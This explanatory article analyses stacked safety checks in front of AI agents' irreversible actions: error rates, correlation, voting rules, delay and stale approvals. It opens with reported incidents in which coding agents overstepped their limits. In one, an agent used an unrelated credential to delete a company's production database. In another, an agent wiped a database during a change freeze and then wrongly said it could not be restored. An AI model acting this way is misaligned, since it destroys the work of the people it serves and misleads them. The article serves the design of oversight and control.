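# Two independent checks before an AI agent's irreversible actions: false positives, delay and what independence requires

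## What is an irreversible agent action, and what is a second check meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, change a database, send a message or move money. Each request the agent makes to another program is a tool call. Both definitions follow Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. Most tool calls do no lasting damage when they go wrong, but a few do. An agent can make one of these within seconds of a mistake, so operators put checks in front of them. A check is any rule, model or person that can allow or block a proposed action before it runs. Some operators require a second check to stop harmful actions that the first one lets through, but it adds delay and will sometimes block harmless work.

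### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and customer-management software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depend on. A day later, before he knew whether he would get the data back, the founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account of the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

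The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a test version of the software, it hit a credential that did not match. It then searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program's requests to another program, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also gave authority over everything PocketOS kept at Railway, its cloud hosting company. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, volumeDelete, for the storage volume that held the production data, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

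Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared from view too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

A legal commentary on Mondaq lists four missing barriers: a token limited to its purpose, a confirmation step, backups kept apart from the data, and human approval for destructive commands. Techzine adds a fifth, a separation between staging and production at the point where the deletion ran. The Mondaq commentary also incorrectly calls the command "unauthenticated". Railway's software verified the token and found it valid, but authentication only establishes that the caller holds a key, not whether this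 use of the key makes sense.

Cursor's standing rules prohibited the model from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project. Cursor's rule, as the agent later reproduced it, referred to commands in the version-control program Git, so it did not strictly cover deleting a volume. Crane counts these as two safeguards that failed simultaneously. Neither was a check, because text in a prompt cannot block a call. Instructions had failed in much the same way nine months earlier, when an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent did this during a declared freeze on changes and despite an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

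When asked to explain the deletion, the PocketOS agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Much of the press coverage called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, which makes it weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

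Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the sequence of events but disputes part of the diagnosis. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the easiest path led users to the broadest kind. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command through the API, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to all deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to review how users create tokens. The main repair was to make deletion reversible by delaying it, and whoever holds the token can still decide to delete.

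Accounts differ on how much data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive stepped in, and the chief executive confirmed this. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months. This matches Crane's first post, written when he had only the three-month-old copy, so Techzine's report most likely describes the situation before the restoration. The later reports all rely on statements from Crane and Railway, but the two had little reason to agree that the data was restored if it wasn't. The disruption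 itself is undisputed, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, puts it at more than 30 hours.

### Reversibility belongs to the system

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect in time and at acceptable cost with the available means of recovery. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on more than the command itself. PocketOS's deleted data was recovered, but too late for the rental desks on Saturday morning.

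Another Railway customer fared differently after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer asked on Railway's forum whether any copy survived, and an employee replied that volumeDelete through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). But Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any, so a copy may well have existed. A backup does not help the customer if support staff do not know about it or will not use it.

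Some weeks later another customer, docrocket-mad (2026), cited the PocketOS rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same help. Here the damaging command had run inside the database, erasing the tables but leaving the volume that held them intact. The two losses look the same to a business owner, but the accepted answer on the forum was that Railway guards against the loss of infrastructure and cannot roll back individual database commands, so it could do nothing without the customer's own backups. The customer then tried to reconstruct the data from the database's internal logs.

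A copy helps only if it survives the event that destroys the original. In 2024, with no AI agent involved, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that replication across Google's regions did not stop the deletion and that a third-party backup saved the data.

Once an agent's action takes effect outside the operator's own systems, there is often no copy to restore. A sent email is in someone else's inbox, and a bank transfer may come back only if the recipient or the receiving bank cooperates quickly. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that snapshots can restore files, databases and configurations, but that transfers and other actions outside a company are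 harder to undo. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can cancel it and issue a new one, which limits the harm to whatever happened in between, but nobody can cancel a leaked medical file.

Users can't rely on the agent to identify which of these situations it is in. After the Replit deletion, IT Brew also reports, the agent told its user that the database could not be restored. The user recovered the data using Replit's checkpoints.

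About 0.8% of agents' tool calls, or one in 125, appeared irreversible when Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 calls drawn at random from its public API. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none.

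The 0.8% figure is rough. Claude judged each call from its immediate context and could not see what backups existed, so it may have counted a deletion with good backups as irreversible and missed one without any. Anthropic also could not separate real work from tests. Because the sample is made up of individual calls, agents that make long runs of small code edits get extra weight. Even so, if only about one call in a hundred is irreversible, an operator can use a check on those calls that would be too slow and expensive to run on all of them, provided that something first identifies them correctly.

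### Kinds of check and kinds of error

Operators can use three kinds of check. A rule layer applies fixed, hand-written conditions without a language model, such as "refuse every volumeDelete unless the volume carries a test label". An LLM judge is a language model that reads a proposed action, usually with some of the task context, and returns a verdict. A judge checking the PocketOS agent's actions could have noticed that repairing a login in staging does not require deleting a storage volume. A human approver looks at the action and says yes or no. IT Brew describes a modest version in which a scheduling agent shows an employee the proposed meeting and asks whether they are sure. Crane wants a stricter confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email, but an agent that can type could enter the name itself.

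A check also has to cover the route the action takes. Railway's dashboard already had a confirmation step and the 48-hour window, but the agent acted through the API, where neither applied.

A check can err by allowing a harmful action, which is a miss, or by blocking a harmless one, which is a false positive, or wrong refusal. False positives are easy to forget after an incident like this one. Abdelwahab notes that automated deployment scripts have long relied on Railway's API to carry out valid commands immediately. Requiring human confirmation there might have saved PocketOS's data, but it would also make every overnight script that deletes disposable test volumes wait until someone was awake to approve it.

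Two or more checks on the same action form a stack, and the operator must decide how to combine their verdicts. Under the veto rule, the action runs only if every check allows it. Under the agreement rule, the stack blocks the action only if every check flags it. The veto rule is the natural choice for irreversible actions because only one check has to catch a harmful action to prevent it, but one mistaken check is also enough to block a safe action.

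Engineers were stacking safety barriers long before AI agents existed. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. The metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment building each hold back radioactive material, so a large release requires all of them to fail. Chemical plants use layers of protection, such as an alarm that an operator answers, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Process-safety engineers multiply the failure probabilities of these layers to estimate how often all of them will fail on the same occasion. Their methods permit this only when the layers work independently of one another.

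The usual case for a second check on an agent rests on the same multiplication. If a rule layer and an LLM judge each miss 10% of harmful actions when tested alone, the rule layer lets through 100 of every 1,000. If the judge also misses 10% of those 100, ten get past both checks. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every check allows, is then 1%, and adding the judge has cut the harm by a factor of ten.

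The calculation assumes that the judge does as well on the 100 harmful actions the rule layer missed as on harmful actions in general. This is statistical independence: knowing that one check erred on a case does not change the probability that the other erred on it. The two separate test results don't guarantee this. The 100 missed actions may be well disguised or ambiguous, and the judge may miss them too. In the worst case, it misses the same 100. Each check still misses 10% on its own, but the joint miss rate is also 10%, so adding the judge has prevented no harmful actions.

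A common cause, one fault or condition that makes several checks fail together, can have the same effect even without hard cases. Crane's two sets of written rules were not checks, but they illustrate this, since both reached the same model as text and one bad call broke both. A single incident cannot show how often this happens to real checks. PocketOS is also a better argument for a first check than for a second, because nothing in its setup could have blocked the call. For an operator who already has one working check, the value of a second depends on how independent the two are and on how much delay and wrongly blocked work it adds.

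## How do misses and false positives combine when two checks are stacked?

In the earlier example, a rule layer and an LLM judge each miss 10% of harmful actions. Suppose the rule layer also blocks 2% of harmless actions and the judge blocks 3%. An operator can calculate the miss rate and the false positive rate separately, because the first is a share of harmful actions and the second is a share of harmless ones. Both matter, because combining the verdicts in a way that lowers one rate usually raises the other.

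### Veto and agreement

Under the veto rule, the stack's miss rate is the joint miss rate, which is 1% here if the checks err independently.

Now take 1,000 harmless actions. The rule layer blocks 20 of them and the judge blocks 30. If the two lists have no action in common, the stack blocks 50. Adding the lists counts any shared action twice, so the overlap has to come off:

false positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − P(both wrongly block)

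f₁ and f₂ are the checks' individual false positive rates. If the checks err independently, the overlap is f₁ × f₂ and the expression equals 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), or one minus the chance that both checks allow the action. In the example, that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%. The overlap is less than one action in 1,000, so the combined rate is only slightly below 5%, the sum of the two rates.

An operator who knows only the separate rates can still put limits on the combined ones. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives bounds that hold whatever the dependence between two tests. In the example, the stack's false positive rate must lie between 3% (the larger of the two rates) and 5% (their sum), and its miss rate between 0% and 10%. Separate test results are thus enough to predict a veto stack's false positives fairly well,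 but they barely narrow down its misses.

Under the agreement rule, adding a second check greatly reduces false positives but increases misses. The stack blocks an action only when both checks flag it, so if the checks are independent, it wrongly blocks 0.06% of harmless actions. But it misses every harmful action that either check allows, which is 10% + 10% − 1%, or 19%, compared with 10% for one check alone.

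Medical statisticians worked out most of this arithmetic for doctors who combine imperfect tests. They call the veto rule the OR rule, or "believe the positive", and the agreement rule the AND rule. Böttcher and colleagues show that the error rates are the same whether both tests run at once or the second runs only when the first does not settle the result. Under the veto rule, the second check must review every action the first allowed. The agreement rule saves time when most actions are harmless, because the second check reviews only the actions the first flagged.

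### What correlation changes

Errors that tend to fall on the same cases make the overlap larger. For two checks with error rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 when the errors are independent and positive when they tend to fall on the same cases. It can reach 1 only if both checks err on exactly the same cases, which requires equal error rates. With rates of 2% and 3%, its maximum is about 0.81, which it reaches when all 20 of the rule layer's wrong blocks are also among the judge's 30.

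The formula applies separately to harmful and harmless actions, and φ can differ between them. In the example, the square root for false positives is 0.0239, so at φ = 0.4 both checks wrongly block 0.06% + 0.96%, or about 1.0%, of harmless actions. The veto stack's false positive rate is the sum of the two checks' rates minus this overlap, which is 5% − 1.0%, or about 4.0%. For misses, the same φ raises the joint rate from 1% to 4.6%.

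| Arrangement | Misses, independent | Misses, φ = 0.4 | False positives, independent | False positives, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer alone | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| LLM judge alone | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Both, veto rule | 1% | 4.6% | 4.94% | 4.0% |
| Both, agreement rule | 19% | 15.4% | 0.06% | 1.0% |

Under the veto rule, then, correlation between the checks' errors increases misses and reduces false positives. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, state the same result for medical tests. Advice to make checks "diverse" rarely distinguishes the two kinds of error, so this is easy to overlook. If the judge and the rule layer block entirely different harmless actions, the stack's false positive rate is the sum of theirs. The ideal second check would catch the harmful actions that the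 first one misses, and the only harmless actions it blocked would be ones the first also blocks.

Correlation affects misses much more than false positives. In the example, correlated false positives can lower the stack's false positive rate from 4.94% to 3% at best, while correlated misses can raise the joint miss rate from 1% to 10%. An operator who can influence only one of the two correlations should reduce the one between misses.

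Repeating the same check tends to add false positives while catching few of the cases the first check missed. Fanshawe and colleagues use data from Oxford patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 129 of 1,299 patients without cancer. The second missed the same cancer, so following up a positive result from either test still detected 90% of cancers, while 48 more patients without cancer received a false alarm, raising the false positive rate to 13.6%. If the two tests had erred independently, the same rule would have detected 99% of cancers, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without, though the first figure is imprecise because it is based on only ten cancers.

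Buying the second test from another manufacturer doesn't guarantee independence either. Böttcher and colleagues analysed nine COVID-19 antibody tests in pairs and found that both tests in a pair detected the same infected sample about 1.4 times as often, on average, as they would if the tests were independent. If each test detects 65% of infections, a factor of 1.42 means that both miss the same 30% of infections, compared with 12% under independence. They also note that manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another. An operator comparing the published accuracy of two LLM judges likewise lacks data on how the judges depend on one another.

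All these formulas assume that each check gives the same verdict in the stack as it gives alone. This assumption fails if one check changes what another reads, for instance by rewriting a prompt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that a stack of seven safeguards wrongly refused 83% of matched benign prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from each safeguard's separate refusals.

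### Voting in industrial safety systems

Process-safety engineers face the same trade-off in hardware. They describe a group of devices by how many must act to shut the plant down. In a "1oo2" (one out of two) arrangement, which is the veto rule, either device can do it alone. In a "2oo2" arrangement, which is the agreement rule, both must act. They call a shutdown without cause a spurious trip, and a failure to shut down in real danger a failure on demand.

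*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains the conflict with two safety valves, one behind the other on a pipeline, that stay open in normal operation. In an emergency, either valve can stop the flow, so the protection fails only if both stick open. But if either valve closes by mistake, the flow stops unnecessarily. In general, if M of N devices are enough to trip the system, it keeps running only if at least N − M + 1 of them don't trip falsely, which means both devices in a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system.

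Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a consultancy's explainer, gives an illustrative example in which adding a second device in a 1oo2 arrangement cuts the probability of failure on demand from 3.3% to 0.14% and doubles the rate of spurious trips. The drop in failure probability is so large because the calculation appears to leave out common causes. The 0.14% is close to what the formula in Ye's paper gives for two devices that fail independently. If one failure in ten struck both devices at once, the same formula would give about 0.45%, and shared failures would account for most of it.

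Shared false trips have the opposite effect. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give a spurious-trip rate of (2 − β)λ for the internal faults of a 1oo2 pair, where λ is the rate for one device and β is the share of false trips that hit both together, so a larger β lowers the total. They call the equivalent result for three devices "slightly odd", because it would mean that common causes reduce false trips. The result makes sense, though, because a fault that closes both valves at the same moment stops the plant once, while two separate faults stop it twice. The counting is the same for the overlap term in the veto formula, though the analogy is limited because a valve fails at a random moment, while a check on an agent errs on particular actions.

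A 2oo2 arrangement reduces false trips but doubles the risk of a failure on demand, according to *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* in Control Engineering. Neither two-device arrangement is good at both avoiding false trips and tripping when needed, so plants that need both often use three devices and let any two of them trip the system (2oo3).

Suppose the operator in the example adds another LLM judge, which also misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones, and blocks an action when at least two of the three checks flag it. For either kind of error, with independent error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, the formula is:

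P(at least two err) = e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃ − 2e₁e₂e₃

The stack then misses 2.8% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.21% of harmless ones, which is better on both counts than any of the three checks alone. A veto rule over the same three checks would miss only 0.1% but wrongly block 7.8%.

The voting result depends heavily on the checks being independent. If the two judges are the same model with nearly the same prompt, they will almost always vote together and outvote the rule layer. The operator then runs three checks but gets the error rates of one judge, 10% and 3%.

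A mixed rule avoids this by blocking an action if the rule layer flags it or if both judges do. When Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 ways of combining three COVID-19 antigen tests, a rule of this shape was among the efficient ones, meaning that no other combination improved one error rate without worsening the other. In the example, the mixed rule misses 1.9% and wrongly blocks 2.1% if all three checks err independently. If the judges are duplicates, the stack performs like the two-check veto rule, with 1% misses and 4.94% false positives. In either case, the rule layer can still block an action alone, which suits irreversible actions better than a majority vote that can override it.

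### A two-stage classifier in use

Anthropic uses an agreement rule in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a mode in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in this mode by default. Fixed rules let through file reads and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the classifier, an LLM judge that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

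The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. Claude Code therefore blocks an action only when both stages flag it.

Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions, dangerous steps that an agent took to be helpful without the user's authority, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside. The second stage released about 95% of the harmless calls and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had stopped.

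In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not match any whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over several runs. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample. A classifier might well miss those more often.

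Readers also can't tell from the published figures how independent the two stages are. The stages share a model, an input and all of the prompt except its last instruction, so their errors are probably correlated. To calculate φ, Anthropic would also have to run the second stage on the actions that the first stage allowed.

The tradeoff may still be sensible for the mode's purpose. Anthropic built the mode mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent with no permission checks, and warns that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. An operator who needs to guard against harmful irreversible actions could use the whole classifier as one check and the example's rule layer as a second, with either able to block an action. If the two erred independently, together they would miss 1.7% of harmful actions and wrongly block about 2.4% of harmless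 ones.

### Wrong blocks over a whole task

A small false positive rate per action can still disrupt a large share of tasks. If an agent takes 20 harmless actions that the stack checks, and each has an independent 4.94% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − (1 − 0.0494)²⁰, or about 64%. With the rule layer alone, it would be 33%. If the two checks' false positives were correlated at φ = 0.4, the stack's figure would fall to 56%.

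Irreversible actions appear to be rare, so few tasks contain 20 of them. Those that do are often bulk jobs, such as deleting a batch of old test volumes. The formula doesn't work for these jobs because it assumes the verdict on each action is independent of the rest. A rule layer gives the same verdict whenever the same conditions hold, so it will block all 20 deletions or none of them.

If both checks behave this way, a bulk job has only a 4.94% chance of any wrong block, but when that happens, all 20 deletions are blocked. The average is about one wrong block per job, whether the checks repeat their verdicts or draw new ones. A job with four kinds of action, each repeated five times, would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. LLM judges probably fall between new draws and exact repetition, since the context they read changes as the task goes on.

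The effect of a false positive also depends on how the agent reacts. In auto mode, Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked an action and asks it to find a safer way, so a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. A classifier that consistently misclassifies one harmless action can produce three denials in a row if the agent keeps trying that action, whereas three in a row would almost never occur if wrong blocks were independent events with a probability of 0.4%.

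Fanshawe and colleagues note that statisticians have developed separate methods for estimating the risk of at least one false alarm over years of repeated medical screening. An operator with logs can more simply count the share of whole tasks in which a check wrongly blocked at least one action.

Process industries already set limits on false alarms. Ye notes that the international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious-trip rate for each automatic safety function. Frequent false trips reduce production, and every restart is another chance for human error. False trips also erode operators' trust until somebody bypasses the protection, so that it no longer catches real hazards.

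### How many blocks are correct

When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a stack blocks can be harmless, even if it blocks only a small share of all harmless actions. If one checked action in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones. The veto stack in the example stops 99 of these if misses are independent, but it also stops 4.94% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 4,935. Only 99 of its roughly 5,034 blocks, about 2%, are correct.

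The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of one harmful action in 1,000. If one action in 100 were harmful, about 17% of the blocks would be correct. At one in 1,000, a stack needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half its blocks to be correct. With one harmful action in 1,000 and the error rates Anthropic published, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with about 17% for the two stages together.

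The agreement rule does much better by this measure. In the example, 81 of its 141 blocks per 100,000 actions would be correct, or 57%. That figure assumes that the two checks' false positives are independent, and it drops to about 8% if they are correlated at φ = 0.4. Böttcher and colleagues recommend the agreement rule when the condition being tested for is rare, because it uses fewer tests and makes a positive result more trustworthy. But they do not account for the harm of a missed case, which can decide which rule to use when an action is irreversible.

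Per 100,000 actions, the veto rule lets through one harmful action and the agreement rule lets through 19. The veto rule therefore stops 18 more harmful actions, but it also wrongly blocks about 4,875 more harmless ones, or roughly 270 for each extra harmful action it stops. This ratio hardly changes if both kinds of error correlate at φ = 0.4. Under these assumptions, the veto rule is better whenever one harmful action would do more damage than about 270 wrong blocks. Losing a production database is usually worse than 270 retries, but it may not be worse than 270 jobs left waiting until morning for a person to release them.

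## How much delay and lost work does a second check add?

A second check delays every action it reviews, including the harmless ones it allows. When it wrongly blocks an action, the amount of lost work depends on what the agent does next, and can range from one retry to an abandoned task.

### Sequence, parallel and cascade

Suppose a fast check takes t₁ = 0.3 s and a slow one t₂ = 4 s. If both review every action one after the other, they delay it by the sum, 4.3 s. If they run in parallel, the delay is that of the slower check, 4 s. In a cascade, the fast check goes first and the slow one reviews only the actions whose outcome is still open. If the fast check flags a share q of all actions, the average delay is:

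agreement rule: t₁ + q × t₂

veto rule: t₁ + (1 − q) × t₂

The slow check reviews only flagged actions under the agreement rule and only allowed actions under the veto rule, so the formulas differ. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier flags 8.5% of actions. At that rate, the average delay is 0.3 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.64 s under the agreement rule and 0.3 + 0.915 × 4 ≈ 4.0 s under the veto rule.

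The small saving in the veto cascade comes only from blocked actions. Every action that runs still waits the full 4.3 s. Running the checks in parallel is slightly quicker for those actions, but the slow check then also reviews actions the fast one would have blocked. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three LLM checks at the same time before each tool call.

A slow check adds less delay if it runs only when faster checks can't settle a case. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses two fast layers to decide the clear cases and sends only the rest to an LLM judge. The judge takes 1.2 s per decision, and an average run in the benchmark makes two calls with outside effects, so judging every such call would add 2.4 s per run. With 3.1% of decisions going to the judge, the average added delay falls to 0.073 s per run. When hand-written rules replaced the trained classifier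 in the first layer, 31% of decisions went to the judge, which works out at about 0.74 s per run.

The judge never checks actions that the fast layers wrongly allow, so this pipeline is not a veto stack. The fast layers also block actions on their own. On tasks from two benchmarks that the classifier was not trained on, the whole pipeline let through only 64% of harmless runs.

### Measured delays

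Researchers have timed many kinds of check on agents. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) times fixed rules inside the agent's own program. The small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) screens what tools return rather than what the agent proposes, but an action check of the same size should take about as long. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares Llama Guard, a model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", with a judge that also writes a reason. The table adds LLM judges from *StepGuard* (2026), Sequeira and colleagues, and Joos and Pradel's *AgentBouncer* (2026).

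| Check | Delay per call | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in the agent's program | 0.1–0.3 ms | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Small classifier | 39 ms (median) | *AgentRedBench* |
| Llama Guard, verdict only | 0.15 s | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| LLM judge | 0.6 s | *StepGuard* |
| LLM judge | 1.2 s | Sequeira and colleagues |
| LLM judge with a written reason | 1.57 s | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| LLM judge reviewing system calls | 3.3 s | Joos and Pradel |

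The papers used different hardware, so the table is useful for comparing orders of magnitude, not for ranking the checks. Checks that call a model several times take longer still. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of simulated robots, the slowest guardrail reasoned about every low-level movement and added 22.81 s per episode.

Whether such delays matter depends on how long the agent takes anyway. The judge that took 1.57 s added about 42% to a 3.75 s agent step, while the judge in *StepGuard* took up only 7.24% of total task time. Joos and Pradel's system lengthened an average coding task from 60 s to 108 s. Its judge ran about eight times per task, and those runs account for only about half of the increase. The rest may come from intercepting the agent's operations or from extra steps the agent takes after a denial.

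### Exempting low-risk actions

A cascade cannot speed up a veto stack much, so the main way to save time is to send fewer actions through the stack. If only the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic classed as irreversible in its study went to the 4 s check, the check would add an average of 0.032 s per call across all calls.

Joos and Pradel check system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. An average task produces about 28,000 of them, and sending every one to the judge would take more than 25 hours per task. Fixed rules and remembered decisions therefore settle most calls, leaving an average of 7.8 per task for the judge.

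Claude Code's classifier does not check file reads, which cannot change anything, or edits inside the project folder. If the agent writes a script there and then runs it, the classifier still checks the run. Anthropic exempts the edits because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. This reasoning holds for files the user has committed to version control, but an agent that overwrites uncommitted work in the same folder may destroy the only copy.

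Users can exempt further commands, but many write rules that are too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some shell commands, and these rules often covered any script in a language such as Python. A script can do almost anything, so auto mode suspends these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

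### Slow answers and human queues

When delays vary, one judge's average response time understates the wait for two judges running in parallel. Suppose each of two LLM judges answers in 1 s nine times out of ten and in 10 s otherwise, an average of 1.9 s. If slow answers are independent, at least one judge is slow 19% of the time, and the pair averages 2.7 s. Slow answers also become more likely over a long task. If both judges review 20 actions, the chance that at least one of their 40 answers is among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

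An operator needs the 95th or 99th percentile of each check's delay as well as its average. For the small classifier in *AgentRedBench*, the 95th percentile was 72 ms, less than twice the median. The delay of an LLM judge on a busy shared service will probably vary more.

With a human approver, most of the delay is waiting for the review to start. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, this wait averages ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of time the approver is busy. If reviews average two minutes, the average wait is 2 minutes when the approver is busy half the time and 18 minutes when the approver is busy 90% of the time.

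An approver's absence adds far more delay. If an agent sends requests around the clock and its approver works eight hours a day, a third of the requests get a prompt answer, but the average wait is still over five hours, and one request in ten waits more than 13. Running an automated check in parallel with such an approver saves no noticeable time. Running the check first is better, because the approver then doesn't have to review actions it has blocked.

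### Approvals that go stale

A slow check can approve an action based on facts that are no longer true when the action runs. Suppose a person reviews a request to delete a storage volume that holds only test data. Before she answers, a colleague moves production data onto it. Her approval was correct for what the volume held when she looked, but the deletion destroys the production data. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

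Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measure the age of an approval in steps of the system it concerns:

age = ⌈Δ / T⌉

An approval's age in control steps is the time from observing the system to acting on it, divided by the length of one step and rounded up. With a 2 s delay and a 0.25 s step, an approval is eight steps old. In five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight steps later. Most business databases change less in a few seconds than these systems do, but an approval that waits overnight for a person has much longer to go out of date.

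The problem also occurs in LLM agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 realistic user tasks to study it. They combined three countermeasures and reduced vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work on ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

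An approval can also fail to cover an action even when nothing changes between the two. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

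Tying an approval to exact parameters addresses the 12. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) links a user's confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource and a fingerprint of the relevant data, and lets the agent use it only once. Approval to delete one volume therefore cannot authorize deleting another. If the fingerprint covers the volume's contents, the approval also lapses when someone moves production data there.

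Expiry limits how old an approval can get. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each approval has a validity period and version numbers, and the component that executes the action rejects the approval if a version is out of date. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that with a fixed period, permission can outlast the task or run out halfway through, and that asking people to renew it too often tires them.

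Shraga and colleagues instead estimate each approval's lifetime by dividing the distance to the safety limit by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, and its loss rate is now 6% and has been changing by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. This method cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, but a sudden jump can still cross the limit before the estimated lifetime ends.

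The most direct remedy is to check again at the moment of execution. Santos-Grueiro has the service verify the approval in the same indivisible operation that makes the change, so nothing can happen in between. The service compares recorded facts instead of rerunning a judge, which adds less than 1 ms on average. In tests where agents tried to publish code after losing permission, a service that checked only the code's version published it all 12 times, while the protected service never did. The protection covers only facts listed in the operator's policy. An operator with a rule layer and a slow judge can get part of this benefit by running the rules again after the judge answers, which adds almost no delay.

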